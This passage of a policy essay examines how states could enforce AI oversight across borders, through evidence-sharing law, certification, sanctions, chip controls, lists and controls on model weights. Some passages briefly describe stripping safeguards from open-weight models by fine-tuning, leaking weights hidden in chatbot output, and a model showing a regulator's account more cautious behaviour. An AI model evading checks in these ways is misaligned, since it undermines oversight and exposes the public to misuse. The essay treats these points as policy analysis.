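If no such arrangement exists, investigators have to use the tools of criminal law. The oldest is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for it. A British prosecutor who wants logs from Johor sends a request to a central office in London, which forwards it to its Malaysian counterpart. Officials there check that the request complies with Malaysian law, and a local court may then order the data centre to hand over the logs. The evidence travels back the same way.

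Requesting evidence from another state is slow because two sets of officials review each request and the foreign state has little reason to hurry. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A developer could finish three 100-day training runs in that time. Many states also help only if the conduct is a crime under their own law, so a request about unlicensed training would probably fail in a country that requires no licence.

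The Microsoft case, which led to the CLOUD Act, arose because American investigators tried to avoid this procedure. In December 2013 they obtained a warrant for a customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails, but the company stored them in Dublin because it decided where to keep emails by the country each user gave when signing up. After Microsoft won its appeal in 2016, a suspect could keep his emails out of reach of an American warrant by lying about where he lived.

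The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but dropped it after Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month. The act covers any data in a provider's possession, custody or control, although the provider can sometimes object that disclosure would break another country's law.

The act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign investigators can send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force, but foreign investigators may not use them to target American citizens or companies. British police could send an American cloud provider an order for a British developer's files, but not for those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain would have to seek the files of these leading developers through mutual legal assistance.

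The European Union's e-evidence regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. A French court can order a cloud provider's office or legal representative in Ireland to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data are stored. Providers that offer services in the EU must comply, and can be fined up to 2% of worldwide turnover if they don't. A court can usually order the contents of files only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Irish authorities can object on certain grounds. If the provider only stores the files for a business customer, investigators should normally go to that customer first, unless doing so might harm the investigation.

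### Logs, weights and incident reports

These tools would be of uneven use against an AI developer:

| Route | Training logs | Model weights | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Obtainable if the other state agrees, probably after the run has ended | A copy, long after others could have been made | Obtainable from the developer, and perhaps from a foreign regulator |
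| CLOUD Act | Obtainable from providers under American jurisdiction, wherever they store them | Probably obtainable, but useless if encrypted without the key | Only copies in cloud storage |
| EU e-evidence rules | Often obtainable within ten days from providers that serve the EU | Probably obtainable as stored content, with the same problem of encryption | Only copies in cloud storage |

Training logs are the best evidence to seek. They record when a run took place, how much compute it used and how the model's performance changed, and most of them would not help a thief run the model. But developers can delete logs, so investigators would want an order to preserve them before arguing about access.

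Model weights are much harder to handle safely as evidence. When a court obtains a dangerous model, it creates another copy, and a police evidence store is unlikely to be as secure as the developer's servers. Most investigators would do better to test the model on the developer's machines, so they need access and cooperation more than a copy of the weights.

Regulators often already have incident reports but may not be allowed to share them with their counterparts abroad. California's SB 53 lets state officials share these reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. A short clause in the statute could allow sharing with them too.

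A larger weakness of all three routes is that they are for criminal investigations. A developer that breaks SB 53 faces civil penalties, and one that breaks the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models faces an administrative fine, so a regulator who suspects that a company has skipped its safety tests usually has no crime to investigate. Prosecutors could use these tools after someone had used a model in a serious cyberattack, for instance, but a regime meant to prevent accidents needs evidence earlier. The third Basel standard would be more useful to supervisors, because under it they settle access to records before they let the work begin.

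### Certifying states instead of companies

Under the 1992 standards, every host has to judge every home supervisor for itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving that job to a new International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and certify states that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies.

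In one version, a certified state would license developers, training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. A company that moved from one certified state to another would face the same minimum rules, and trade restrictions would discourage it from moving to an uncertified state.

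The model comes from civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well states oversee their airlines. The US aviation regulator also assesses foreign authorities itself, but leaves them to oversee individual airlines. If an authority falls short, the regulator can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

Whether a state enforces its law matters more than how the law is written, but is harder to judge. Luxembourg had a banking regulator throughout the BCCI affair, and the exchange of tax data affected hidden money only in havens that enforced the rules strictly. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation check results as well as statutes, as the Financial Action Task Force does with money laundering.

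Certification also helps keep trade secrets within the developer's country. An inspector who checks a leading developer's safety may learn its training methods, and the developer's government will not want an official from a rival state to learn them. Under this proposal, the international staff would review the national regulator's work rather than inspect the company itself. They would therefore have to trust the regulator's account of companies it may want to protect.

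It is hard to imagine the organisation withdrawing a certificate from the United States or China. Trager and colleagues propose requiring each state to write the trade restrictions into its own law, so that they would be enforced unless a government acted to stop them. They concede that this would require more political will at the start, and that if a major state left, others might follow.

Their threshold of 10^24 operations is outdated, as they expected such figures to become. Runs of that size are now so cheap that a state would have to raise the limit or license many fairly ordinary projects.

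### An international inspectorate, or a ban

Other proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. States declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors visit sites, take measurements and check seals. If they find a violation, the agency can refer it to the UN Security Council but can't itself punish the state. A similar agency for AI could count chips and inspect data centres without relying on the host state's word.

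Trager and colleagues object that the leading powers agree on much less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. The established nuclear states all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, while the United States and China are competing over AI. They also note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technical secrets. The five recognised nuclear powers also choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rule might leave out most of the data centres in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

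Some researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI development directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22 and require owners to declare any cluster bigger than 16 H100s. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

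A ban simplifies the inspector's decision, because someone who finds a forbidden run does not have to judge whether the developer tested the model properly. But finding the run becomes much harder, because 1,000 H100s can do 10^24 operations in about a month. The 16-chip limit amounts to two ordinary servers, which would need about five years to reach 10^24 on their own. The drafters presumably set the limit that low to catch people who link many small clusters. Governments would have to let inspectors into a great many buildings at their universities and companies.

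Neither an agency nor a treaty is likely to come quickly. Bank supervisors took 17 years to get from the Concordat to the minimum standards, and did so only after a major fraud. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and admitting others later, which seems more realistic than waiting for every state to join.

### The institutes in late 2026

The nearest thing to an international supervisor today is a network of government institutes that study and test AI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on testing models, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable.

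The network has no power to inspect a developer or stop a training run, and its members have narrowed its declared purpose. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American member, wrote that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Shared test methods are still useful because a host can't rely on a home supervisor's results without knowing how the tests were done.

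Events in 2026 showed that a home state can influence who gets access to AI models without a statute. In June, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the justification for the request: "because they're American companies".

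The administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is short but long enough to miss a release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, also reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

The American claim to go first is familiar from bank supervision, where the home authority has the main responsibility for a banking group. But a host country's supervisor can refuse a bank entry if it doesn't get what it needs. Britain had no law that let it keep an untested model off its market, so it could only wait for Washington to relent.

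### Military work and small regulators

Most of these schemes leave out military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence because defence rules are often unpublished, so researchers cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. The same model can serve a hospital and an army, so a treaty's definition of the exemption matters a great deal. Trager and colleagues exempt only systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A commercial model would apparently remain under civilian supervision even if the army later bought it. Exempting any model with a military customer could remove most of the leading developers from that supervision.

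The other persistent difficulty is finding people who can do the work. The British institute has recruited strong technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector, but few governments can do the same. Germany decided to found an institute in June 2026 but had not settled what it would cover, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). A country with one large data centre and no leading developer has even less reason to build such a staff.

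Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own courts imposed any penalties. Malaysia could do something similar now by inviting British inspectors to Johor under an agreement between the two governments. Malaysia would still need a few officials of its own who understood the findings well enough to order the operator to stop.

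## Pressing states and firms that stay outside

Malaysia might decide not to invite foreign inspectors. A regulatory haven profits when other countries are strict, and it profits more each time another haven gives up the business.

### Why the last haven gains most

Suppose ten havens share $100 million a year from developers that want to avoid a safety regime. Joining the regime would be worth $30 million a year to each haven, perhaps through easier access to chips and foreign investment.

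| Havens still outside | What each earns by staying out | Better choice for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | Join |
| 5 | $20 million | Join |
| 4 | $25 million | Join |
| 3 | $33 million | Stay out |
| 1 | $100 million | Stay out |

Seven havens join one after another, and the other three stay out. If the regime won over two of those three, the last one would earn the full $100 million, and the regime would have to offer or threaten something worth another $70 million a year to get it to join.

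The economists Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) worked this out for tax havens in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, adding that the remaining havens compete less with one another and keep more of the profit. In their model, persuading havens one at a time costs more than a single agreement with all of them, and may never succeed. In the example, a treaty that took effect only when all ten had signed would solve the problem, because a haven that refused would still be sharing the business with nine others. But it would also give every haven a veto, including one that objected for an unrelated reason.

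A haven for computing would grow more slowly than a haven for money, because a small island can register any number of companies but can't quickly supply several gigawatts of power. Some developers would also comply with the regime rather than move to one of the last three havens, so the $100 million would shrink. Even so, a regime that relies on persuasion alone will probably stall before it is complete.

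### Cutting off foreign banks

The harshest way to press states and firms that stay outside is to punish firms in third countries. The United States can do this because so much of the world's trade uses dollars. Suppose a buyer's bank in Paris sends dollars to a seller's bank in Dubai. Each bank usually keeps dollars in an account at a correspondent bank in New York, and the payment moves from one New York account to the other. This step, called dollar clearing, brings the payment onto American territory even though the buyer, the seller and both banks are foreign.

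Between 2004 and 2012 BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba under American sanctions. Its staff left the clients' names out of payment messages so that American banks would not notice who they were. Much of this business was legal in France. In June 2014 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion, which wiped out most of its profit for the year. New York's banking regulator also suspended part of the bank's dollar clearing for 12 months.

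BNP had broken American law by using American banks. Secondary sanctions go further and penalise third-country firms for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the deal involves no dollars or Americans. A bank that ignores them can lose its correspondent accounts. Few large international banks could accept that, so most obey without facing a case first.

The threat has little effect on a bank that hardly uses dollars. In 2012 the United States cut off Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank controlled by a state oil company, for handling Iranian business. Kunlun had little other international business to lose and remained one of the main channels for payments between China and Iran. Its position was much like that of the last haven in the example, because each bank that gave up Iranian customers left more for Kunlun.

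### How Europe tried to resist

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its secondary sanctions. European governments wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran, so the EU updated its 1996 blocking statute, a law that forbids firms to comply with another state's extraterritorial rule. The statute also lets European companies sue for losses caused by the American sanctions.

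Large European companies mostly left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a big gas project there the same month the EU's update took effect. It had said earlier that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. The French government might have fined Total for leaving, but if it had stayed, the American government could have stopped it from raising money.

The EU's Court of Justice softened the statute in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its phone contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank, and its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that a company may not end a contract just to obey the American sanctions, but that national judges must consider how much the company would lose by keeping it. Companies that would lose the most therefore have the strongest case for complying with the sanctions.

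France, Germany and Britain also set up a payment channel called INSTEX in January 2019. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay another European company that sold medicine to Iran. A matching arrangement in Iran would settle the other half, so no money had to cross the border. INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it three years later. They blamed Iran for obstructing further deals, but few European companies had wanted to use it, because they could still lose their American customers even if they avoided dollars.

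### Evasion through third countries

Sanctions on Russia since 2022 have let much more through. Western exporters stopped shipping many electronics to Russia, and traders in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia began to supply them instead. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

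In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. But exporters found smaller banks and payment agents, and exports for the whole of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023.

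The evasion was expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the price of export-controlled goods sold by China to Russia rose by 87%, compared with 9% for those it sold elsewhere. An army at war will pay such a markup, but a company trying to save a few million dollars on safety tests would probably not pay nearly double for its chips.

### Chips and cloud access compared with dollars

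In AI, the closest equivalent to dollar clearing is the supply of advanced chips. The American government could refuse chips to any operator that hosted an unlicensed training run, regardless of where the operator was or who the developer was. It already threatens foreign firms in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access lists temporary export bans among the possible penalties for those involved in evasion.

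Chips are about as hard to replace as dollars, at least for now and outside China, but withholding them takes much longer to have an effect. A bank that loses its New York accounts can't make dollar payments the next morning, while a data centre that loses its supplier keeps running with the chips it has. The operator might finish a 100-day training run long before it wants to buy more. Chip controls therefore work best against operators that plan to expand, and badly against a developer that needs only one run.

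A cloud provider can act faster, because it can lock a customer out within minutes. The customer is cut off as suddenly as if it had lost dollar clearing. But a lockout works only if the customer rents from a provider the regulator can reach, and a customer can prepare by renting from several providers or from a local one.

### Putting a country on a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standards against money laundering, puts pressure on countries by publishing lists, since it has no power to fine them. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list" and agree to a plan for fixing them. The FATF calls for stronger measures against the very few on its "black list", such as North Korea and Iran. Many banks around the world respond to the lists by asking customers from a listed country for more documents, charging them more or closing their accounts.

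Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 for the International Monetary Fund. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country. The listing may not explain all of this large drop, because countries are often listed while their governments or banks are in trouble for other reasons. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used bank payment messages and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

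Governments react to the lists. The FATF named 23 countries and territories as non-cooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 it had removed all of them because they had changed their laws, though they may not have enforced the changes.

Much of the harm falls on people who have not laundered money, such as families waiting for money from relatives abroad or small importers whose banks have lost their correspondent banks. Poor countries also find it harder to get off the list because they have few officials to draft laws and inspect banks. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and gave the least developed countries more time. The United States has never been on the list, despite its anonymous shell companies.

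An AI regime could list countries that let data centres operate without checks. Listing would mainly make financing harder, because data centres are so expensive that most builders have to borrow. The American list of five countries with a higher risk of diverting chips already seems to have had this effect in Brazil, where ByteDance plans a 300-megawatt data centre at the port of Pecém, its largest outside China. Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that banks had hoped to complete a $1.2 billion loan for the project in November but are now reassessing it because of the new controls. Work on the site is continuing, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026).

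The lenders' caution is understandable. A site of that size could run roughly 200,000 H100s, and the November rule can require a licence for about 760. Without licences, the banks would have lent $1.2 billion for a building with no chips in it.

Lenders are a weaker chokepoint than the dollar, though, because Abu Dhabi or the Chinese government can pay for a data centre without them. A list would therefore put the most pressure on countries that need foreign capital.

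The American list also lacks some of what makes the FATF's lists tolerable. The FATF's members agree on the standards, send assessors and tell a listed country what to fix. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the November rule names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gives no evidence of particular cases in Brazil. A Brazilian official trying to get the country off the list would have little guidance on what to change.

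### Collecting what the haven does not

The global minimum tax removes a haven's reason to stay outside, whereas lists and sanctions punish it for doing so. More than 140 countries and territories endorsed the tax in 2021. It sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose such a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5%. It pays €5 million there and owes another €10 million to reach the floor, leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings. The haven may collect this top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The haven therefore cannot lower the group's total bill and can only decide whether to collect the €10 million itself or leave it to another country.

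This changes the havens' incentives more than a threat would, because a haven gains nothing by being the last to stay outside. Bermuda, which had long had no tax on corporate profits, introduced a 15% tax for large groups in 2025. The Bahamas, Jersey and the United Arab Emirates adopted similar taxes.

According to the EU Tax Observatory, the tax was at first expected to raise worldwide corporate tax revenue by nearly 10%, but a growing list of loopholes has halved that figure. Low-tax countries can also give some of the money back to companies through subsidies and tax credits.

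That estimate came before the biggest exception, which is for American groups. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the top-up to American groups, but dropped it when the G7 countries agreed in June to exempt those groups. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. A haven can still collect its own top-up from an American group, but if it chooses not to, no other country can use the minimum tax to collect the money. Some of the old incentive has therefore returned, though the haven can't offer everything it used to, because the United States taxes its companies' foreign profits under its own rules.

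For AI, a country could carry out the checks that a haven skipped. If a developer trained a model in a country without safety rules, France, for example, could require full testing at the developer's expense before the model went on sale in France. A model from a country with adequate rules would need only a short review. Developers would then save little by moving to a haven, and the haven could attract more business by adopting proper rules of its own.

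The comparison fails for harm that happens before a sale. France can collect a missing €10 million years later, but it can't undo a theft of the weights during training. It also can't do anything about a model that the developer only uses internally.

Control over market access gives governments leverage, but less than control over dollars does. A big bank without dollars loses much of its business, whereas a developer that stays out of Europe can still sell to the rest of the world. Governments can also restrict market access in ways that give a developer no reason to behave better. In October 2026 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). By the newspaper's account, the order depends on where a company comes from, so a Chinese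 developer could not regain those customers by testing its models more carefully.

### Inspection on arrival

Shipowners can choose which state has the main authority over their ships by registering them in a country such as Panama or Liberia, but the ships still have to call at other countries' ports. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can board any ship in port, check its equipment and crew, and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. After repeated detentions, they can ban it from the region's ports.

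The treaties on ship safety also require port states to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined, so an owner gains nothing by choosing a flag state that never signed. The Paris group publishes how each flag's ships have performed, and inspects ships more often if their flag has a poor record. Delays can cost a tanker's owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so registering under a lax flag may prove expensive.

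European inspectors detained more than 9% of the ships they inspected in 2000 and around 4% in recent years. Since 2011 they have aimed their inspections more at risky ships, which should have pushed the rate up, so the improvement is probably real. *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records and found 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may be chance, because a ship inspected when its condition is unusually bad will tend to look better the next time anyway.

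The system depends on ships coming into port. At the end of 2022, the G7 countries and their allies barred Western firms from carrying or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Since then, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear owners and doubtful insurance has grown quickly. Estimates of its size run from about 600 ships to well over 1,000, depending on the definition. Some of the ships fly the flags of registers that do not exist. The tankers load in Russia, unload in countries such as India and China, and sometimes transfer oil from ship to ship at sea.

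By December 2025 the EU had barred almost 600 of these tankers from its ports, but the ban has little effect on ships that never planned to enter them. Coastal states have only limited rights to stop a tanker sailing past. Finland boarded one, the *Eagle S*, in December 2024 because investigators suspected that its anchor had damaged an undersea power cable. A Helsinki court dismissed the case the following October because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters.

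App stores, payment companies and regulated cloud providers could play the role that ports play in shipping, by asking for proof of testing before they help anyone offer a powerful model. A regulator has one advantage over a ship inspector, because it can test many models through an ordinary customer account without the developer's permission. These tests would not show it the training logs, and a developer that recognised the regulator's account could give it a more cautious version of the model.

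This is a much weaker chokepoint than the dollar, and a weaker one than a seaport, because a tanker has to unload somewhere while a chatbot can reach its users directly from a server in an unregulated country. The regulator could still make such a service hard to find and pay for, which would keep away most ordinary customers but not someone determined to find an unrestricted model.

### When the largest states resist

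Pressure works best on a small country that needs something from a large one. The two countries with the leading AI developers are also the two best able to resist pressure, and both have resisted it.

The American government regards many European and British digital rules as attacks on its companies. In June 2025 it broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chips against countries with digital taxes or regulations. The same month, the forum 4chan sued Ofcom, the British regulator that later fined it, in an American court. In December the American government barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

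Of these threats, the one about chips matters most for AI oversight. European regulators would enforce the EU AI Act largely against American developers, and European data centres buy their chips from American companies. Before fining OpenAI, a commissioner would have to consider whether the US government might restrict those chips in response. The EU has not abandoned its rules, but it does not control the chip supply, which is the strongest means of enforcing them.

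China has built legal defences against American pressure. Under its blocking rules of January 2021, Chinese companies must report foreign laws that stop them from trading normally with third countries, and the Commerce Ministry can forbid compliance with those laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed in June, lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas, and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them. A cloud provider that dropped ByteDance to satisfy the American government could therefore be sued in China, a serious risk mainly for providers that do business there.

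China has also copied the American method, announcing a measure in October 2025 that was very close to the American foreign direct product rule. Some foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce.

### How four governments answered the chip rule

Malaysia had a lot to lose from the American chip rule of November 2026. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and it quickly said that data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips there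 for their own markets.

Anwar may have been talking about something other than the rule. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he describes a condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The rule's summary contains no such condition and is mainly about chips going into data centres. Anwar could promise to protect Chinese factories without saying whether Malaysian data centres would keep serving Chinese developers.

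Singapore's government defended the country's reputation, saying that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also said that her government was talking to American officials and still investigating Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

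Brazil's government began by assessing the impact of the US chip restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz notes that a planned public supercomputer, with a budget of about 1 billion reais, may need American licences.

Igor Lucena, a Brazilian economist, called the rule possibly one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. He told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the country could hardly buy the most advanced chips anywhere else. He also thinks Washington listed Brazil partly because it regulates large technology companies. He offers no direct evidence, but a government that shares his suspicion will see little point in improving its customs checks.

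None of these three governments appears to have told its data centres to disobey. Some observers even see a chance for Southeast Asian countries to strengthen their own oversight, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026).

China protested strongly but held back from retaliating. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026), and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But a week later the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, when it could have retaliated just by letting the suspension run out.

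The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) suggests that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. China can wait because it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". That option may make American officials more willing to grant licences, though it is too early to tell.

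### Whether pressure lasts

The case for pressure is that without some penalty for staying outside, a few countries will always do better by refusing to join, and the developers most eager to avoid oversight will gather there. Pressure has also worked quickly on small states, and often the threat alone is enough. Every tax haven gave in within five days of the G20's threat in 2009, and Malaysia took about two days to tell its data centres to comply with the chip rule.

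Critics of sanctions reply that each time a government uses a chokepoint, people learn to manage without it. Tankers that had carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil were available for Russian oil in 2022, as were traders experienced in such shipments. Russia and China now settle most of their trade in their own currencies. Jack Lew, then the American treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could eventually drive business away from the American financial system.

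The dollar has held up well since then. It was on one side of 89% of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. People use dollars largely because everyone else does, so a rival currency has to win over a great many users at once. American chips have some of the same protection, because so many engineers write software for them, but their position is probably less secure. If a Chinese company makes a good enough chip in large numbers, a single data centre can train a model on it, whatever chips other data centres use.

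The chip rule gives China another reason to speed up its own chipmaking. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. If the United States enforces the rule strictly, much of the demand for that compute will go to Chinese chipmakers.

A rule that allows access to chips on safety conditions should give countries less reason to build their own chip industries than a rule that denies them chips outright. A developer that spends $140 million on a training run might pay a few million more for tests, and no country would build a chip industry to save that amount.

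China might still refuse safety conditions written in Washington. It has been a member of the FATF since 2007 and exchanges bank records under the OECD's standard, so it accepts some financial rules shared with other governments. But those rules apply to bank accounts, and neither China nor the United States has yet agreed to let anyone else set conditions for its leading AI developers.

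## Model weights that have left the regulated territory

A developer that sends a model's weights from California to Singapore still has them in California. If a court orders the Singapore office to delete its copy, nobody can be sure that an engineer there hasn't made another. By contrast, a French taxpayer who moves €1 million from Zurich to Singapore empties the Zurich account. Because the money is in one place at a time, France can tax it whenever officials find it, and a court can order the bank to send it back.

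Copied weights lose some of their value as better models appear. A company that steals a two-year-old model gets a poor product to sell. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, so aging reduces the commercial harm from a copy more than the risk of misuse.

### Transfer, theft and publication

Suppose the developer copies the weights to its own servers in Singapore so that Asian customers get faster answers. The same managers control both copies, and a regulator in the company's home state can order them to shut down either copy. The main new risks are that someone could break into the Singapore site or that Singapore's government could seize the servers.

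Requiring a licence to send weights abroad does little to stop thieves, who won't apply for one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people already had copies. Police can pursue a thief and a regulator can fine a developer for poor security, but neither can get the weights back, so the useful rules are those that require the developer to guard them.

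Developers that publish their models' weights give up control of them on purpose. Most publish through Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A developer can take down its model's page, but people keep the copies they have downloaded.

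Publishing a model's weights can also put it beyond oversight. A company that keeps its weights private can see what its customers ask for, close an account and repair a faulty safeguard. Once it publishes them, other people can run the model on their own machines and remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Nobody is then in a position to carry out a duty to monitor customers. The EU AI Act relaxes some of its documentation requirements for open-source models, except those with systemic risk.

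### The attempt to license weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the American list of controlled exports for the first time, as part of the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the control on the grounds that a model trained on chemical or biological data could provide instructions and troubleshooting to people who would otherwise lack the skill to make a weapon.

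The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company needed a licence to send them to any country, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS would refuse by default if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Britain.

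An exemption let companies based in those 19 places hold the weights almost anywhere except Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, provided the site met security standards. An American developer could therefore have run its model on its own servers in Malaysia, but would probably not have received a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian company.

The security standards in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) addressed theft by requiring operators to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and to limit how much data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text, per second. A busy chatbot sends out far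 more than that, so without the interface a thief might hide pieces of the weights among its answers.

The rule also reached weights made abroad. If a Korean company trained a large enough model in Seoul on Nvidia chips, the weights came under American law because the chips did. Modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, were covered too. A cloud provider that helped a company from outside the 19 places train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

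None of this applied to published weights. American export law has long exempted technology that anyone can obtain, and BIS decided that the economic and social benefits of open models in particular "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay separate from Gomes's paper. A ban on publication might also have conflicted with the US Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that free speech protection covers source code, although weights are a harder case because no person wrote the numbers and nobody can read them.

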